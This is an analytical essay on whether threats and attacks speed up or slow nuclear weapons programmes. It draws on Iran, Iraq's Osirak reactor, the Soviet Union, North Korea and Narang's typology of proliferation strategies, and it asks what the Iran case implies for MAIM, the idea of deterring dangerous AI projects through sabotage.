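Some Iranian politicians believe that a bomb would have protected their country. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament asked the leadership to review its defence doctrine. According to Iran International, they argued that Ali Khamenei's religious ruling forbade using nuclear weapons but not building and storing them as a deterrent. North Korea built nuclear weapons and has not suffered an attack like those on Iran, which appears to support their case. But North Korea was dangerous to attack even before it had the bomb, because its artillery could reach Seoul.

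Iran's pause was a mistake only if a dash for a bomb had a good chance of working. Iran could have made weapon-grade uranium in days, but it would then have needed months to build a bomb, and inspectors would probably have noticed the missing or further enriched uranium. Israeli intelligence also knew where many of the scientists lived. If Iran had a one-in-six chance each month of finishing a weapon, and its enemies had a 30 per cent chance each month of detecting the work and attacking, the formula used earlier for Bas and Coe's model implies that Iran would have finished first only 40 per cent of the time. Even if it had, one untested bomb might not have deterred Israel or the United States.

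The other reading, that Iran provoked the attack by coming so close to a bomb, explains only part of what happened. Iran's progress did give Israel a motive. Israel's stated reasons point that way, and the stockpile more than doubled in the eight months before the bombing. But Netanyahu said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, before most of that increase, and the new plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 can't have caused an attack the next morning. Iran had also held enough 60 per cent uranium for a bomb since 2022 without being bombed. By 2025 Israel had an opportunity as well, because Hezbollah was much weaker, Iran's air defences were damaged and the American president was willing to join in.

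Both readings can be partly true. Iran stayed for years in a position that alarmed its enemies without giving it a weapon to deter them, but this does not mean that rushing to build one would have been safer. Verified restraint has the better record, since the known killings and explosions largely stopped under the 2015 agreement. That protection lasted only as long as the United States kept to the agreement.

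Neither reading explains the 2026 war well. Iran said its enrichment had stopped, and the earlier bombing had wrecked its known plants, so it was probably further from a bomb than in June 2025. But it had not accounted for its uranium, and nobody could check whether it was enriching in secret. This fits Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state that cannot or will not prove it has stopped may be attacked anyway. The February war also had aims beyond the nuclear programme. Both attacks came during negotiations, which may matter most to a government considering a halt. Iran had not agreed to give up enrichment before either attack, so the attackers did not break a promise to spare a state that had stopped. But another threatened state could reasonably conclude that talking about a halt provides little protection.

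### Iran as a model for MAIM

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja, proponents of MAIM, called the sabotage of AI projects "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They made the comparison to distinguish MAIM, which disrupts a project before it is finished, from nuclear deterrence.

Iran's enemies used most of the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage to bombing and a wider war. As far as is publicly known, Iran still had no nuclear weapon in early December 2026, so the attacks had not failed if the test is preventing a finished weapon.

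But MAIM's supporters also hope that mild sabotage will persuade a state to hold back, so that rivals rarely need to take more severe steps. In Iran, mild sabotage bought time but did not persuade the government to hold back. The clearest example is from April 2021, when Iran lost centrifuges and responded by enriching uranium to a higher level. Its enemies eventually had to bomb, and they attacked again eight months later. Backup copies could make it harder to stop an AI project from recovering, but running them would take far more equipment than the single hidden centrifuge cascade that could turn Iran's surviving uranium into bomb material.

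The effect on inspections is a more serious problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards transparency. The 2015 agreement gives this some support, since Iran accepted it after years of Israeli threats, sabotage and severe sanctions, though it also received sanctions relief. Actual bombing had the opposite effect. In September 2026 the UK government (2026), speaking for four Western countries, complained that the IAEA had had no sight of Iran's highly enriched uranium for over a year. MAIM depends on rivals knowing when an AI project is approaching a dangerous limit, and the attacks on Iran took away much of the equivalent knowledge about its nuclear programme.

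Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it could block the Strait of Hormuz and cause a worldwide fuel crisis.

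## Do threatened and attacked programmes speed up?

China, Israel, Iraq and Iran each responded differently to the threat of attack, and four countries are too few to show which response is usual. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang compares all the states known to have explored nuclear weapons. He finds that few of the states that wanted a bomb built it as fast as they could, and that fear of attack is one of the main reasons. Most earlier researchers had assumed that all such states would build as fast as possible.

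### Four ways to pursue a bomb

Narang sorts nuclear programmes into four strategies. A hedging state collects the skills and equipment for a bomb but puts off the decision to build one. A sprinting state builds the bomb as quickly as possible, with little effort to conceal it. In sheltered pursuit, a state builds a bomb while protected from pressure by a great power that needs its help with something else. A hiding state puts secrecy ahead of speed and hopes to present the finished weapon as a fait accompli.

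Narang predicts a state's strategy from a series of questions, which *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022) sets out in order. If a state faces no serious threat, it will only develop useful technology, as South Africa did until 1974. If it faces a threat but a great power has formally promised to defend it, it will keep the option of a bomb in case the promise fails, as Japan has done since the 1950s. A threatened state without such a promise will still wait if its politicians disagree about the bomb, as Sweden's and Switzerland's did.

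A state that gets past all these questions starts to build. It sprints if other countries cannot easily stop it by military or economic means. If they can, it looks for a great power to shelter it, and if it finds none, it hides the programme.

By Narang's count, 29 states have explored nuclear weapons, 19 have actively tried to build them and 10 have succeeded. Some changed strategy along the way, which gives 46 cases:

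| Strategy | Cases | Cases that ended in a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 26 | 0 |
| Sprinting | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | 4 | 3 |
| Hiding | 10 | 1 |

The hedgers had not yet tried to build a bomb, so they don't count as failures. China was the one sheltered state that did not get a bomb under protection; it lost Soviet help and then sprinted. The six sprinters were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. They all built a bomb, but this is weak evidence for the value of speed, because they were large or advanced countries that would probably have succeeded at a slower pace too.

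### Strong states hurry and weak ones hide

The states Narang calls sprinters hurried in the open because they had relatively little to fear, which is almost the opposite of racing to escape an attack. On his account, a state that expects an attack and has no protector will usually give up some speed for secrecy. If he is right, threats do not generally speed up nuclear programmes.

The cases mostly fit. The ten hidden programmes include those of Iraq, Libya, Syria, Taiwan and South Korea, all of which had reason to fear that a stronger country would stop them. China fits less well. American officials seriously considered a preventive attack on it, although Narang holds that the early sprinters faced no serious threat of one. China may have been safer than it looked, because an attack would have been difficult, but its leaders' choice to test early suggests that a fairly strong state can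 hurry while feeling threatened.

Hiding a project slows it down and also makes it harder to protect, because a state cannot defend a site without drawing attention to it. Syria built a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, in a plain building surrounded by rubbish, and left it without air defences. American and Israeli analysts had seen the building in satellite images for years but had not thought it important. In March 2007 Israeli agents copied files from the laptop of the head of Syria's atomic energy agency and learned what was inside. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that September, probably a few weeks before Syria would have loaded the fuel.

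South Africa is the only state to have built a bomb by hiding its programme. Narang dates the hidden programme from 1974 to 1979, making it about as fast as the sprinters' programmes, which took four to nine years. Hidden programmes are therefore not always slow, but South Africa had already spent several years developing nuclear technology. Its programme was also hard to monitor because the United States did not have good coverage of the southern hemisphere, as Narang explains in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

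Of the other nine hidden programmes, Pakistan's gained American protection after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and later succeeded. Bombing ended only two of the remaining eight, Iraq's and Syria's. American pressure was enough to stop Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on the United States for their defence. A vulnerable state therefore has to worry about sanctions and losing allies as well as air strikes, and finishing quickly might not prevent sanctions or keep its allies.

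Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review that shares the book's title, finds the theory's reasoning partly circular, since a threat is usually why states want the bomb, and the theory begins by asking whether there is one. Switzer also argues that a state cares whether its protector would really fight, which a signed treaty does not settle. France, for example, had an American guarantee but did not trust it, and it sprinted when the theory predicts that it would hedge.

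The theory gets 40 of the 46 cases right. This is less impressive than forecasting 40 of them correctly, because Narang already knew the outcomes. Hindsight could especially affect the judgement of whether a state was "vulnerable", since it is easy to assume that a programme was safe from attack if nobody attacked it.

### The Soviet Union and North Korea

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb very quickly, while some American officers and commentators were talking of preventive war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin set up a committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, to produce the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one almost exactly four years later.

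Fear of an imminent attack does not seem to have been Stalin's main motive. The historian David Holloway reports in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin told the project's leaders that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power, and asked for a bomb in the shortest possible time because it would remove a great danger. But Holloway argues that Stalin did not expect war soon and worried more that the United States would use its nuclear monopoly to extract concessions. Stalin also gave the order to hurry before most of the American talk of preventive war, so that talk can't have started the rush.

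Soviet engineers saved time by copying the American plutonium bomb, whose design spies had obtained. Copying also made failure less likely, because the design had already worked. But shortcuts at the plutonium plant in the Urals exposed many workers to dangerous doses of radiation and released liquid waste into the Techa river, which supplied water to villages downstream.

The Soviet government kept quiet about its test of 29 August 1949, and President Truman announced it in September. A state that had raced to deter an attack would normally want its rival to know it had succeeded, but Stalin had very few bombs at first and may have feared that the news would provoke the Americans.

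North Korea took much longer. Narang dates its pursuit of the bomb from 1979 to its first test in 2006, and says it could not have succeeded without China's protection. Switzer notes that China could have stopped the programme but found a nuclear North Korea tolerable if it held off the United States and South Korea. North Korea had China's protection and artillery within range of Seoul, so it did not need to finish by a particular date.

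A protector's shelter can be incomplete. While the United States was tolerating Pakistan's programme, the country's main enemy, India, considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant in 1984 and again in 1986–87.

North Korea also agreed to a partial halt. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, it stopped using its Yongbyon reactor to make plutonium for weapons, and inspectors could check this. The deal delayed its plutonium route to a bomb. But it pursued a second route, enriched uranium, while the agreement was in force, and the United States was late in keeping its own commitments, according to Shaw.

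North Korea's missile programme looks more like a sprint. In March 2017 The New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic sabotage of the programme in 2014. Many launches of one medium-range missile failed in 2016, which could be due to sabotage or poor engineering. North Korea kept testing at a high rate, turned to new designs and launched its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017. In November it declared its nuclear force complete, then paused long-range tests. The pause is consistent with the government having hurried to build a particular deterrent.

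If the sabotage reports are right, the sabotage did not persuade North Korea to slow down. It is less clear that the sabotage caused the faster testing, because a country whose missiles keep failing has to test more often to find out why. North Korea also had nuclear weapons and its other protections by then, so testing openly was much less risky for it than announcing the reactor would have been for Syria.

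### When rivals attack

A sprint is more dangerous if haste provokes rivals to attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examine when states attack the nuclear facilities of countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons. They collected all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked such facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested statistically what made these cases more likely.

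*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* argues that states attack when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb. According to the paper, they feel more threatened if the two countries have had a violent conflict before, if the country seeking the bomb has a very autocratic government, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests are opposed.

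The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance alone would rarely produce so large an estimate, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.8. A later check of Fuhrmann and Kreps reproduced these figures using the original data and code, which rules out a simple calculation error but does not show that the same pattern would appear in new cases.

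Fuhrmann and Kreps also find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. This seems to contradict Narang's view that strong countries can sprint safely. The conflict may be partly because the study counts attacks that governments only considered. One example is the American debate about attacking China, in which fear of retaliation played a part. Rivals may be as likely to consider attacking a strong country as a weak one, but less likely to carry out the attack.

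None of the three conditions is about the programme's pace, so the study cannot show whether speeding up provokes an attack. It suggests that much of the danger comes from the relationship between the two countries. A state that has recently fought its rival starts out more likely to be attacked, and changing the programme's pace will not change that history.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons were targeted. Several of these attacks took place during wars already under way, such as the Second World War and the 1991 Gulf War, so they are weak evidence about when a government would start a conflict to stop a project.

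Narang also looked at military conflict more generally, counting the military disputes that each state that got the bomb, apart from the two superpowers, had in the twenty years before and after getting it. Disputes were more frequent from about ten years before the bomb until about ten years after it. Narang treats the first weapon as the finish line because he thinks other states can then no longer practically prevent the country from becoming a nuclear power. But his figures suggest that the danger of conflict lasts longer, as it did for China.

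These disputes may not have been about the bomb. Narang points out that the pressure may have pushed states to seek nuclear weapons, that other countries may have wanted to destroy unfinished programmes, and that the new nuclear states may have behaved more aggressively. Only the first explanation would mean that threats encouraged the programmes.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examine whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. They study attacks intended to delay a country's acquisition of nuclear bombs, including those made during wars. Such an attack can delay a bomb in the short term but bring it closer later on if the government responds by putting far more money and people into the work. Researchers have argued most about whether this happened after Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq.

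### The Osirak dispute

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq was building with French help under a 1975 agreement. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started up. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it could not wait, because bombing a working reactor might cause a meltdown.

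Supporters of the raid believe that without it, Iraq would have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the war easier. The politics blog Duck of Minerva quotes one writer's claim that the raid halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever". Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, wrote that Iraq's programme was never fully resumed. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls that claim deeply misleading at best because it leaves out what Iraq did in the 1980s.

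The main evidence against the Osirak raid comes from *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer's history based on several new Iraqi sources. She finds that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build nuclear weapons ten years later.

Her account of Iraq before the raid matters as much as her account of what followed. If Iraq was already working hard on a bomb, the raid probably delayed it, but otherwise there was much less to delay. USC Dornsife quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized", which she based partly on interviews with Iraqi scientists. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* adds that the reactor was poorly suited to a weapons programme.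 France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons, and the IAEA would have been checking the fuel. Narang similarly classes Iraq as a hedger until 1981 and a hider from then until 1991.

In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, the Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri says that colleagues who had refused to build weapons for Saddam Hussein became angry enough after the raid to agree. This is direct testimony, but scientists who later worked on a bomb have an obvious reason to say that an attack drove them to it.

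The programme grew after the raid, though the figures are rough. An Iraqi insider quoted in *Operation Opera*, an encyclopedia article, recalled that Iraq had invested 400 million dollars before the raid, and that the programme afterwards expanded to 7,000 people and 10 billion dollars. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* cites the journalist Bob Woodward's lower figure of 5,000 people. These figures don't show how much of the growth the raid caused. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave it another strong reason to want a bomb. A programme that moves from buying a reactor to building its own enrichment plants will also need many more people anyway.

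More effort did not necessarily produce a bomb sooner. Iraq largely gave up the plutonium route and turned to enriching uranium, which it could do in buildings that were easier to hide. It had to develop much of the technology itself, and its main enrichment plant was still behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Whether the raid looks like a success depends partly on when one judges it. Suppose, for illustration, that without the raid there was a 30 per cent chance that Iraq would use Osirak to build a bomb, which would have taken eight years. Suppose also that the raid made Iraq certain to pursue a bomb, but by a route that took twelve years. The raid would then have cut the chance of Iraq having a bomb in 1990 from 30 per cent to zero, but raised the chance of it having one by 1994 from 30 to 100 per cent, unless something else stopped the programme first. The 1991 war and the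 inspections after it did stop the programme, so neither side of the debate can show how the slower route would have ended.

On balance, the evidence favours Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that Israel's raid on the reactor made Iraq want a bomb more and work harder for it. But Iraq also became more secretive and had further to go, and nobody can say whether the raid sped up or slowed its progress towards a bomb.

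The lesson may not apply to attacks on more advanced programmes. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center distinguishes between bombing a research reactor that might one day help a weapons effort and bombing a state that is mastering every step of making nuclear fuel. Iraq in 1981 had little equipment to lose and had not firmly decided to build a bomb, so the attack could persuade it to. If a government is already committed, bombing can add less to its determination and may destroy equipment that took years to build.

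### Programmes that left no trace

There have been only nineteen serious attempts to build a bomb in eighty years, so even the clearest contrast in Narang's figures, between sprinting and hiding, is imprecise. If every hidden programme had the same chance of success, independently of the others, one success in ten would be consistent with a true chance anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The programmes are not independent, because several shared the same regions and rivals, and researchers cannot easily enlarge the sample.

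The cases also leave out governments that considered a bomb and dropped the idea because they feared an attack. The Hill's *Trump’s bombs won’t solve the nuclear proliferation problem* reports the strategist Matthew Kroenig's argument that leaders who saw the United States bomb Iran in 2025 will think twice about starting a programme. The article rejects bombing as a policy, but bombing could have this effect even if it is a bad policy. If rivals threatened ten states, seven might give up before anyone outside noticed and three might hurry. Historians would then find only the three that hurried, and could wrongly conclude that threats never work.

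Shaw makes a related criticism of Narang's book, which examines only states that explored nuclear weapons and so cannot explain why most countries never did. Debs and Monteiro expect a weak state under threat not to try at all, whereas Narang emphasises the many that hid their programmes. Both could be right about different states, but only the hidden programmes leave evidence such as laboratories and defectors. Monteiro and Debs (2014) compare the states' circumstances in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* by rating the threat each faced, its relative power and the protection its allies gave it. These ratings help, but they depend on judgement and cannot reveal a decision that a government never wrote down.

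Rivals also tend to threaten the programmes that worry them most, which are often the fastest. Suppose some programmes would take five years each and others fifteen, and rivals threaten only the faster ones. If the threats delay each of those by two years, the threatened programmes will still take only seven years, eight fewer than the rest. A researcher who only compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that threats speed programmes up.

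Comparing the same programme before and after a threat avoids some of this problem, which makes Iraq in 1981 and Iran after the 2021 explosion at Natanz useful cases. But governments rarely face one change at a time. Iraq was also fighting a war, and Iran was holding nuclear talks.
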